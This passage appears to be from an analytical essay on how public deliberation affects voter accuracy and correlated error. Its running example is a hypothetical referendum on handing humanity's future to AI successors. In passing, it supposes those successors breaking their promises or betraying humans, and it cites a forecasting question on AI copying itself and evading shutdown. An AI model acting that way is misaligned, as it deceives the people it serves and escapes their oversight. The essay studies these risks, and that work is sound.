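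Discussion can't supply evidence that nobody has. In a country where everyone knows the same two trials and the same dozen arguments, another conversation adds almost no information and doesn't raise the limit on how accurate voters can be. But it may still make them more confident. Suppose a familiar argument justifies odds of 3 to 2 in favour of "no", or 60 percent confidence. A voter who hears it from five neighbours and counts it five times ends up with odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent.

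Discussion can help most when evidence exists but is scattered. If three people have each seen one of the hidden sides, they can work out the exact chance by talking. Discussion is also riskiest then, because the few items people happen to mention can outweigh everything they leave out. In Bauer and Haret's model, large groups ended up wrong when each voter started with too small a share of the evidence.

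Suppose nobody ever sees how the die lands. People can still pool what they know, but they can't learn whose judgment to trust. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, discussion beat an immediate vote only if members were good enough at recognising who was reliable, and people often judge reliability by track record. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether she was right, but a philosopher who is wrong about machine consciousness could keep her reputation for life. Even a known outcome may reveal little about a forecaster's reliability, because a single forecast of 30 percent is neither correct nor incorrect by itself, as Collins notes in *Group deliberation*. Voters who approved the handover might eventually learn whether the successors kept their promises, but they couldn't take back the vote.

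### When one person can convince a group

Having few experts matters less if they can prove what they know. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis studied this property, demonstrability, in 1986. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) write that it depends on whether a sound method for finding the answer exists, how many group members know the method, and whether the others accept it once someone explains it.

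Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, even though we don't know whether Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. This answer is demonstrable, so someone who sees it can convince almost anyone in a few seconds.

If a group finds the answer whenever at least one member has it, psychologists say that "truth wins". When nobody can prove an answer, the option most members favoured at the start usually prevails, so "majority wins". The difference is largest when few people know the answer. If each member has probability s of finding it alone, a group of five in which truth wins is right with probability 1 − (1 − s)⁵.

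| Chance that one person finds the answer alone | Group of five, truth wins | Group of five, majority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested much larger groups at a science festival in 11 French towns. The 1,958 participants sat in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people, worked on a problem in silence, and then discussed it with the people around them. After discussion, the share who solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda rose from 12 to 84 percent, and the share who solved an arithmetic problem rose from 41 to 91 percent. Of the 13 groups that worked on these problems, only two had a correct majority before talking, but all 13 did afterwards.

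Discussion helped less with questions of fact. Most people guessed far too low when asked how many elevators the Empire State Building has. In all six groups, the average guess moved closer to the true number, 73, but the typical individual error fell only from 55 to 48. When people estimated the number of goals scored in the 2010 World Cup, individual error fell from 96 to 52, but the groups' averages didn't consistently improve. In two further problems, people judged how much compensation someone deserves, for example for losing a little finger at work. Mercier and Claidière draw no strong conclusion from these because they had no correct answer.

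The extra time to think may explain some of the improvement, since no group spent the whole session in silence. But in an earlier experiment by the same team, correct answers spread faster when people discussed them than when they only saw their neighbours' answers. It is less clear how discussion does this. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have watched groups at work, so nobody knows how often the members who are right show the others why.

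### When groups magnify a shared bias

Models in which voters pool evidence usually assume that everyone weighs it correctly. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, point out that recent versions of the jury theorem make this assumption, and ask what happens when voters' reasoning is flawed. Kerr and colleagues had already looked for an answer in research on 15 kinds of bias and found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups. Groups magnified the bias more often than they reduced it, but neither pattern was dominant.

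They attribute the mixed results to how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision and how common the bias is to begin with. Suppose a video of an AI system pleading for its freedom makes each viewer ten percentage points more likely to favour a succession plan, even though the video has no bearing on the plan. People then talk in groups of five, and each group adopts the view most of its members started with.

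- If the public is closely divided, the video raises individual support from 45 to 55 percent. The share of groups that favour the plan rises from 41 to 59 percent, so the groups nearly double the bias.
- If the public is strongly opposed, the video raises individual support from 10 to 20 percent. The share of groups in favour rises only from 1 to 6 percent, so the groups halve the bias.

The same reasoning applies to juries. According to *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999), Kerr and colleagues' analysis implies that juries resist improper information better than individual jurors only when the case is fairly one-sided.

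Groups can also magnify errors of logic. The "conjunction error" is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. A voter would make it if she thought the successors were more likely to both be conscious and keep their promises than to keep their promises. If the majority wins, 84 percent of five-person groups will make such an error when 70 percent of people do, but only 16 percent will when 30 percent of people do. In the experiments that Kerr and colleagues review, groups likewise did worse than individuals when the error was common and better when it was rare.

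This is surprising, because a simple proof shows that the conjunction error is an error. If members who saw the mistake had always persuaded the rest, a group would have needed only one of them. Whether an answer can be demonstrated evidently depends on the audience as well as the question. An engineer's statistical audit of the successors might convince statisticians and still be just another opinion to everyone else.

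*Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* reports a similar effect in an experiment on base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. When individuals neglected base rates, groups neglected them more. When individuals gave too little weight to details of the particular case because the source was inaccurate, groups gave those details even less.

This magnification is less alarming for a national vote than it looks. If the video moves support from 45 to 55 percent, it changes the result even without discussion, and discussion in small random groups then only widens the margin, as in group polarization. The groups' main fault is that they fail to correct the error, even though many of them included people who knew better.

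### Arguing with people who disagree

Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore think argument can correct such errors if the right people take part. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), they propose that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments. On this view, people are biased when they produce arguments because they look mainly for points that support their own side. They are less biased when they evaluate other people's arguments because they gain from accepting good ones.

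This division of labour works when people disagree. Each side finds weaknesses the other has overlooked, and neither has to be impartial. It fails when someone thinks alone or, as in group polarization, talks only to people who agree with her, because nobody looks for the other side's arguments.

In one experiment, people estimated the numbers of deaths from leading causes in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. Nearly a third of the groups were more accurate than their best member, and groups whose members started with more varied estimates did better. Another study found that people learned more facts supporting their own view when they discussed an issue with family and friends, but more facts supporting the other side when they took part in a deliberative poll.

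Mercier and Landemore apply their theory to any question that has better and worse answers, including moral ones. But the evidence on political deliberation is weaker than the evidence on logic problems. They rely partly on observers' opinion that participants reached sensible conclusions, and they concede that existing studies can't separate the effect of arguments from that of new information. The theory also assumes that listeners can recognise a good argument. On AI succession, people who disagree might find every flaw in one another's reasoning and still be unable to tell which ones matter.

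### Months of argument about extinction

The closest real test is a pair of organised debates about whether AI will destroy humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants explained their forecasts to one another and could earn money by being persuasive.

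The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. One had often waited more than a week for a reply, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

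The institute then tried a more intensive format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The table gives each group's median answers.

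| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
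| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

A sceptic would need evidence that multiplied her odds by about 333 to move from 0.10 percent to 25 percent. After the debate, the medians still differed by a factor of about 208. Some of the small change in forecasts had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously.

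Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap between the groups to broader assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often doomed less intelligent ones. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and the groups expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

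This result suggests that shared evidence doesn't always produce agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, under which ideally rational people can't keep disagreeing once they all know one another's conclusions. But the theorem applies only to people who start with the same assumptions, and these two groups clearly didn't.

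The debate didn't make everyone conform, which is a sign of independence. But both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Even so, the groups' answers suggest that each group supplies far fewer than 11 independent opinions.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. After months of discussion among well-informed people with opposing views, both groups still erred in the same direction.

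The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes. Accuracy on those questions was unrelated to how worried people were about the long term, so a voter couldn't use these track records to decide which camp to believe. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than simply extending existing trends.

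The participants in both debates had thought about the future for a living or as a serious hobby, and most voters haven't. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a less expert audience at Harvard. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns about AI, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Among 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk, given in broad ranges, rose from around 50 to around 70 percent.

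| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence. They may have learned something true. The samples are tiny, the audience chose to hear this speaker and so is not a cross-section of the public, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. But one would expect this pattern if people with few arguments of their own are easier to move. If so, a national debate on succession would move most voters more than it moved the forecasters, and a persuasive speaker would tend to move them in the same direction.

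### What voters could prove to one another

The four questions behind the ballot differ in how far anyone could show an answer to be correct. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used language models to compare opposing arguments about AI risk, found that the dispute over existential risk is mainly about causes and forecasts. One side sees AI as a product whose makers can predict and control it, while the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures people cannot foresee. On the succession ballot, this disagreement would centre on whether the successors would keep their promises.

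Nobody could prove before the vote that the successors would keep their word, because no trial can give a system lasting power over humanity and then take it back. But one well-documented betrayal could prove that they sometimes break it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, although theoretical arguments hadn't. Deliberation could therefore help the public recognize untrustworthy successors, provided that someone has records of the betrayal and the public can follow them.

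The question of consciousness fails the first condition for demonstrability because there is no accepted method for answering it. Researchers with rival theories have tried to settle their differences through joint experiments. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one of these experiments, explains that the theories can differ so much that it is hard to design a test for which they all make confident predictions. Voters could still expose bad arguments. For example, someone might show that a chatbot's moving description of its pain closely follows a novel in its training data. That would discredit the description as evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot feels anything.

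Whether the successors would have good lives depends partly on whether they would be conscious. Testers could demonstrate some of the other relevant facts, such as which tasks the systems avoid when they have a choice, but couldn't prove that pleasure matters more than freedom or that getting what one wants makes a life good.

People can at least show one another what their principles imply about whether replacing humans could be right. Someone who objects to extinction only because of the suffering it causes must either accept a painless, voluntary end to humanity or revise that principle, and logic alone can't settle which. Facing that choice may bring them closer to the view they would hold on full consideration, but someone else could hear the same argument and choose the opposite.

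A voter who will say "yes" only if all four questions have favourable answers should vote "no" once one answer is proved unfavourable. Probably none of the favourable answers can be proved. Discussion is therefore better suited to exposing a bad plan than to confirming a good one. If nobody can prove any answer either way, the public's initial lean would probably decide the vote, and most Americans seem to lean towards "no".

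Taking the questions separately may itself help. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, highlights a 2025 study in which Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues attribute the success of deliberating crowds to breaking a problem into parts. If voters argued about the whole plan at once, they could overlook a proof about one trial amid disagreements about what humanity is worth.

### How independent voters are before they talk

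Voters who had never discussed AI succession would still have seen the same films about robot uprisings, read the same news and listened to the same party leaders. Their errors would already be correlated, so discussion could reduce their independence by less than the classic jury theorem implies.

Suppose discussion adds 0.05 to the average correlation between votes. In an electorate of 100 million independent voters, the effective number of votes would fall from 100 million to 20. If the correlation were already 0.10, the effective number would fall only from about 10 to 7, and a fairly small gain in competence could make up for that loss.

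Discussion might also replace a bad influence with better ones. Suppose a quarter of voters judge the plan by a famous film, which is no more reliable than a coin toss. The rest vote independently and are right 60 percent of the time. If the film is misleading, 45 percent of voters are right, so the majority is right only when the film is, which is half the time.

A public debate then persuades some of the film's followers to rely on an expert report that is right 70 percent of the time. After the debate, 10 percent of voters follow the film, 15 percent follow the report, and the independent voters' competence rises to 0.65. The majority is wrong only if the film and the report are both wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens 15 percent of the time, so majority accuracy rises from 50 to 85 percent. The same number of people still follow someone else's judgment, but they are now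 split between two sources.

This argument has limits, however, because discussion may add new influences without removing the old ones. People who have all seen the film may bring it up in every conversation and take one another's agreement as confirmation. Existing influences may also partly offset one another, since voters belong to different parties and trust different newspapers. A national debate built around one report could expose all these voters to the same influence.

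Even when votes are already correlated, a little more correlation can do harm. In the shared-cue example, increasing the share of followers from 16 to 17 percent crosses the one-sixth threshold, so majority accuracy may fall sharply even though the effective number of votes barely changes.

It is hard to measure how independent people's judgments are on a question they have barely considered. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. If a change in format can move answers that far, the wording of a ballot could affect millions of voters at once, whether or not they had discussed the question.

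The experiments support both sides. Discussion slightly reduced a shared error in the French groups, but the forecasters still underestimated AI as a group afterwards. Results from the Harvard audience suggest that the baseline argument is weakest for newcomers. Before the event, newcomers' estimates were about the same on average as those of people who knew the subject well, but afterwards they were higher. Many voters might know AI succession mainly from films, and the first persuasive speaker they heard could overturn those impressions.

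## Ways of organising deliberation that limit shared error

The organisers of a national debate can decide what people hear, whom they talk to and whether one group's conclusions reach another, though they can't create evidence about the successors. These decisions affect how many voters make the same mistake. Most ways to reduce shared mistakes require time or money, and some stop useful evidence from spreading.

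### A sealed vote before discussion

Voters could each mark a ballot and write down their reasons before any organised discussion, and officials would keep the results sealed until after the final vote. This guards against cascades, because nobody can copy a result she hasn't seen. It would also give both sides a reason to argue, if neither knew it was ahead. In Bauer and Haret's model, only dissenters spoke, because everyone had seen which side was losing.

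In the French experiment on large groups, Mercier and Claidière had people write down five answers in silence before they talked. The discussions went well, but every group followed this procedure, so the results don't show how much the silent writing helped.

The sealed vote could also serve as a safeguard if the law required a "yes" in both the sealed and final votes. Suppose a bad plan has a 20 percent chance of passing the sealed vote and a 10 percent chance of passing the final one. The chance of a mistaken handover would be 2 percent if the two errors were independent, but still 10 percent if every mistaken final vote followed a mistaken sealed one. However, a good plan would fail if people came to understand it only through discussion, and writing down an opinion may make people reluctant to change it.

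### Mixed groups, kept apart

Random mixing works against group polarization because most people then hear objections to their views. It helps less when nearly everyone agrees, because many groups then have no dissenters. Larger groups would reduce that problem, but each member of a group of 24 would have less than four minutes to speak in a 90-minute session.

Keeping the groups apart stops one group's mistake from spreading to the others. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants first worked alone on eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

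The average of just four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. This is possible because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose the right answer is 100 and people guess 60 on average. However many guesses we average, the result stays about 40 too low. Now suppose discussion raises the average group answer to 85, with a standard deviation of 30 between groups. The average of four groups then typically misses by

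√(15² + (30/√4)²) ≈ 21

Discussion made answers within each group more alike but made the groups differ more from one another, so it helped to sample from many groups. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people who each came from a different group, the error was 26 percent lower than when they took five people from each group. The chance to reconsider doesn't explain the improvement, because revising made the averages less than 3 percent more accurate on questions that nobody had discussed.

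A later experiment suggests that the groups did well partly by breaking problems into parts. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 125 groups of four in online chatrooms. The groups' agreed answers had 39 percent less error than the averages of their members' initial guesses. Some groups just combined those guesses, while others broke the problem down, reasoning for example that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres to a floor. Groups that broke the problem down tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. In a further experiment, groups told to break problems down did better than groups told to combine their guesses.

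These were quick questions with numerical answers, and most people know something about tall buildings. A group could divide the question about promises in a similar way, by asking how often the successors broke their word in trials and how often testers would have noticed. It is much less clear how to divide the question of consciousness into parts that ordinary people can estimate.

Isolation also keeps evidence from spreading. If one group includes an engineer with a damning test log, millions of other groups will never hear of it. Organisers could reduce this problem by holding two rounds of discussion. After the first, each group would publish its evidence and reasons but not its vote, and people would then discuss this material in new groups.

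### More than one briefing

Well-mixed, isolated groups can still all be wrong if they read the same flawed briefing. Organisers could instead ask several teams to prepare briefings independently, each with its own panel of experts, and give each group one of the briefings at random.

Suppose a sound briefing leaves 60 percent of its readers voting correctly, a flawed one leaves 40 percent, and each briefing has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. With a single national briefing, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time. With five independent briefings, each read by a fifth of the electorate, 52 percent of the electorate still votes correctly if two are flawed. The majority is wrong only if at least three are flawed, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

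The benefit shrinks if the teams share sources. If half of each briefing's risk of error comes from one laboratory's work that all five teams rely on, the majority is wrong about 11 percent of the time. This is the main difficulty for a vote on AI succession, because few people have studied how the successors behave, and they probably know one another's work. Voters who received a worse briefing than their neighbours might also complain, with some justification, that the process was unfair to them.

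### A duty to disclose evidence

A law could require the government, both campaigns and the companies that built the successors to publish, by a fixed date, all the relevant evidence they hold, including evidence that hurts their own case. The pooling models support such a law, because in them groups go wrong when the winning side stays silent or when a few widely shared pieces of information outweigh the rest.

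Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend deliberation that is "participatory", meaning that everyone shares a substantial part of what she knows (for example, more than half), and "neutral", meaning that no piece of evidence has an advantage. They don't require people to contribute equally, so an engineer may talk far more than anyone else, as long as she reports the tests that went badly as readily as those that went well.

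Requiring disclosure makes people share more, but it doesn't make deliberation neutral. If each side publishes thousands of pages, most voters will still take in only the emotional video. Organisers would have to spend more time explaining the statistical audit than the video, because the audit is harder to understand. They could also mark which reports rely on the same trial, since, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note, evidence from similar sources should together count for less than the sum of its separate weights.

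Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe an unusual case in which even participatory, neutral discussion does harm. Suppose a few people all hold the same evidence, while everyone else has none and abstains. Those few then decide the vote using all the available evidence, and discussion can only make the result worse, for example if the others absorb just part of that evidence and start voting. Few people would abstain from a vote on the future of humanity, so this case matters less here than it might for a technical referendum.

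Enforcement would be hard, because a company that hides a bad test result may be the only one that knows. Rewards and legal protection for employees who report hidden results would help. Some test results might show people how to misuse the systems, so independent inspectors would have to read those in private and summarise them.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces conversation with written rounds:

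1. Each participant gives an estimate and her reasons, without her name.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons.
3. Participants revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

Anonymity keeps people from deferring to a famous scientist or moving towards the view their friends admire. It doesn't help if the arguments are slanted, and seeing the average answer can still draw people towards a shared mistake.

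Deliberation would lose much of its benefit if participants exchanged estimates without reasons. Mercier and Claidière cite several studies in which discussion improved accuracy substantially more than merely seeing other people's opinions did. A Delphi process should therefore circulate participants' reasons in full, and perhaps withhold their estimates until the last round.

The coordinator who writes the summaries has great influence, and a careless summary would mislead everyone at once. The rounds are also slow. The method probably suits the expert teams that write the briefings better than it suits 100 million voters.

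### Deliberation by everyone

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed Deliberation Day, on which a whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. With ten people to a group, 100 million voters would form 10 million groups, and finding a trained moderator for each would be nearly impossible.

Software may solve that problem. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2021 deliberation in which 962 Americans met by video in 104 small groups to discuss climate and energy. An automated moderator gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted quiet members, stepped in when people were rude, and asked each group when it was ready to move on. A control group of 661 only answered the surveys.

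Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, participants who cared more about climate change were clearly more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, a link that was almost absent in the control group. The two groups looked alike on crime, which the event didn't cover. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that automated deliberation can lead people to vote more in line with their considered views, and that it could prepare a whole electorate for a referendum. They don't settle how much diversity each small group needs.

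The study shows that deliberation can be extended to many more people, but that alone wouldn't protect against shared errors. Almost all the changes of opinion, among both Democrats and Republicans, were towards doing more about climate change. Much of this was probably learning, since the science of climate change is well established. But if 10 million groups read the same mistaken briefing about the successors, their opinions could shift together just as easily. Mass deliberation would therefore need several briefings, and preferably several moderating programs.

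It would also need a great deal of people's time, which might be better divided among fewer people. Arrhenius and Markström model this trade-off with voters who start with a 50% chance of being right, improve steadily with time and err independently. If the total time is fixed, three people who share it do worse than one person who has all of it and learns at the same rate. The three must learn more than twice as fast to do better for some amounts of time, and at least three times as fast to do better however much time there is.

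Suppose everyone starts with a competence of 0.5, and 1,000 hours are available, each of which raises one person's competence by half a percentage point. Twenty-five people with 40 hours each reach 0.7, and their majority is right 98 percent of the time. A thousand people with one hour each reach only 0.505, and their majority is right about 62 percent of the time. If everyone starts at 0.55 instead, both majorities are right more than 99 percent of the time, and the larger one does slightly better. The case for a small, well-prepared body is therefore strongest when most people begin with almost no idea of the answer.

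### A mini-public that advises everyone else

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review combines the two approaches, since a small panel deliberates and every voter can read its statement. Its first case, in 2010, was a measure to lengthen prison sentences for some sex crimes and repeated drunk driving. Surveys put public support at 67 to 73 percent, but the panel opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3 (Gastil, 2017, *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*).

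*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) describes an experiment with 431 Oregonians who had not yet voted. About two thirds of those who hadn't read the panel's statement planned to vote for the measure, compared with 40.5 percent of those who had. Among people who had been undecided in August, 78 percent of readers ended up opposed, compared with just under half of non-readers. The measure still passed with 57 percent of the vote.

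These figures give a rough estimate of the panel's influence. The result among readers is consistent with 39 percent of them adopting the panel's verdict and the rest voting as before, since 61 percent of two thirds is about 41 percent. Just over 40 percent of Oregon voters knew about the review that year. If they had all read the statement, about 16 percent of the electorate would have followed the panel, just under the one-sixth share at which a wrong cue decides the result when other voters are right 60 percent of the time. By 2012, 52 percent knew about the review, and the same calculation gives about 20 percent, which is over the threshold.

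The true shares were probably lower, because some people who knew about the review didn't read the statement. But far more people would probably read a panel's report on AI succession than a page about sentencing. Above the threshold, the nation's judgment would be only as reliable as that of two dozen people and the experts who briefed them.

Public distrust of mini-publics would offer little protection against shared error. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) reports surveys from three states in which only 25 percent of respondents trusted a mini-public to make decisions for the wider public, and 39 percent did not. Telling people about random selection, expert advice and the length of the deliberation didn't raise trust. Yet the panels' statements influenced voters largely regardless of how much they trusted mini-publics.

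Gastil argues that the statement is an aid to voters rather than a cue, because people read the reasons as well as the verdict. In 2012 a panel backed a tax reform by 19 votes to 5, but its statement opened with a warning that the reform might not increase school funding as promised. In an experiment that year, readers answered about four of ten factual questions correctly, roughly twice as many as people who had read nothing. A voter who understands the reasons can reject a bad one, though she may still accept a false claim that she can't check.

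Several panels would be safer than one. Suppose 30 percent of voters follow a panel that is right 80 percent of the time, and the rest judge independently, each being right 60 percent of the time. With one panel, the majority is right 80 percent of the time. If the same followers divide equally among three such panels with independent errors, the majority is wrong only when all three panels are, so it is right about 99 percent of the time. To keep the errors independent, each panel would need its own briefing and experts. The official pamphlet could print all three reports side by side so that voters could see where the panels disagreed.

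### More time

Oregon's panels have four or five days. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity needs far longer before it makes irreversible choices. They propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then work out what is valuable before doing anything as ambitious as settling space. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Humanity would presumably not vote on AI succession until the reflection was over.

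The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects in effect that a long reflection would breed conformity. He argues that ordinary choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within decades they add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent it from ending, and it could last forever.

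In a forum discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter says that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people may be well suited to a static world. Another points out that powerful AI will probably arrive within a century or two, so a reflection lasting many centuries might finish too late to matter. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

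Hanson's objection is weaker against a delay of ten or twenty years, which wouldn't require freezing society. But it does show that a "no" may be less reversible than it looks, because people who grew up under a long ban on succession might be unable to take even a good case for it seriously. Countries that each deliberated in their own way would be less likely to settle into one shared view.

Any delay would help most if people used it to run new trials of the successors rather than repeat familiar arguments.

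### When only "yes" is final

Holding the vote again after every "no" seems cautious, but it gives a bad plan many chances to pass. Suppose every plan put to the vote is bad, and each vote has a probability w of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistaken "yes" in n votes is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If each vote has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly approving a handover, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in seven votes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. With one vote every ten years, a mistaken handover would be more likely than not within 60 years of the first vote.

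| Chance of a wrong "yes" each time | 1 vote | 7 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 88% |
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 33% |

Independent errors among voters in one election cancel out, but independent errors across elections increase the risk of making an irreversible mistake at least once. If each of seven votes has a 10 percent chance of such a mistake, the total risk is about 52 percent when the errors are independent, but stays at 10 percent when the same misconception decides all seven.

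A rule that succession must win two votes in a row, several years apart, would cut the risk over seven independent votes from 52 to about 5 percent. It would also make good plans harder to pass. A plan with an 80 percent chance of winning each vote would have only a 64 percent chance of winning the first two. The rule would help less if the same error persisted from one vote to the next, so the second vote should use new briefings and new experts. A law could also forbid another vote until there was important new evidence, which would stop supporters from repeating the vote until they won by chance.

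### A test for aligned errors

Organisers could measure how far a deliberation makes people err together by running a trial before the national debate:

1. Four independent teams each write a briefing.
2. Organisers assign people at random to one of the briefings, and then either to an isolated discussion group or to reading alone.
3. Everyone votes in secret before and after.
4. Analysts compare the results across briefings, separately for those who talked and those who only read.

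Suppose each briefing goes to 30 groups of ten, which makes 1,200 people in discussion groups. Afterwards the "no" vote is 62, 60, 45 and 61 percent under the four briefings, with an average of 57 percent. These results differ by more than chance would explain. If the correlation between members of the same group is 0.1, the variance between briefings is about 0.005 after subtracting sampling noise. The correlation that a single national briefing of this kind would create between any two voters is then

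ρ = variance between briefings / [μ(1 − μ)] ≈ 0.005 / 0.245 ≈ 0.02

where μ is the average "no" share. This would limit the effective number of votes to about 50, however large the electorate. Four briefings give only a rough estimate, but even a rough one would warn organisers against relying on a single briefing.

Comparing the discussion groups with people who only read the briefings shows what discussion adds. If the gap between the briefings with the highest and lowest results is 5 points among readers and 17 among discussion groups, discussion has made voters more dependent on what they read. If the gap is smaller among discussion groups than among readers, discussion has corrected some of the briefings' errors.

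This comparison can't reveal a mistake that appears in all four briefings. To look for one, testers could run a new trial of whether the successors keep their promises, and hide the results from everyone until each group has predicted them. If the groups erred in the same direction whichever briefing they had read, they would probably share an error that changing the briefing can't remove. This test can't be used for questions about consciousness, or about whether it could be right to replace humans, because testers have no way to obtain the answers.
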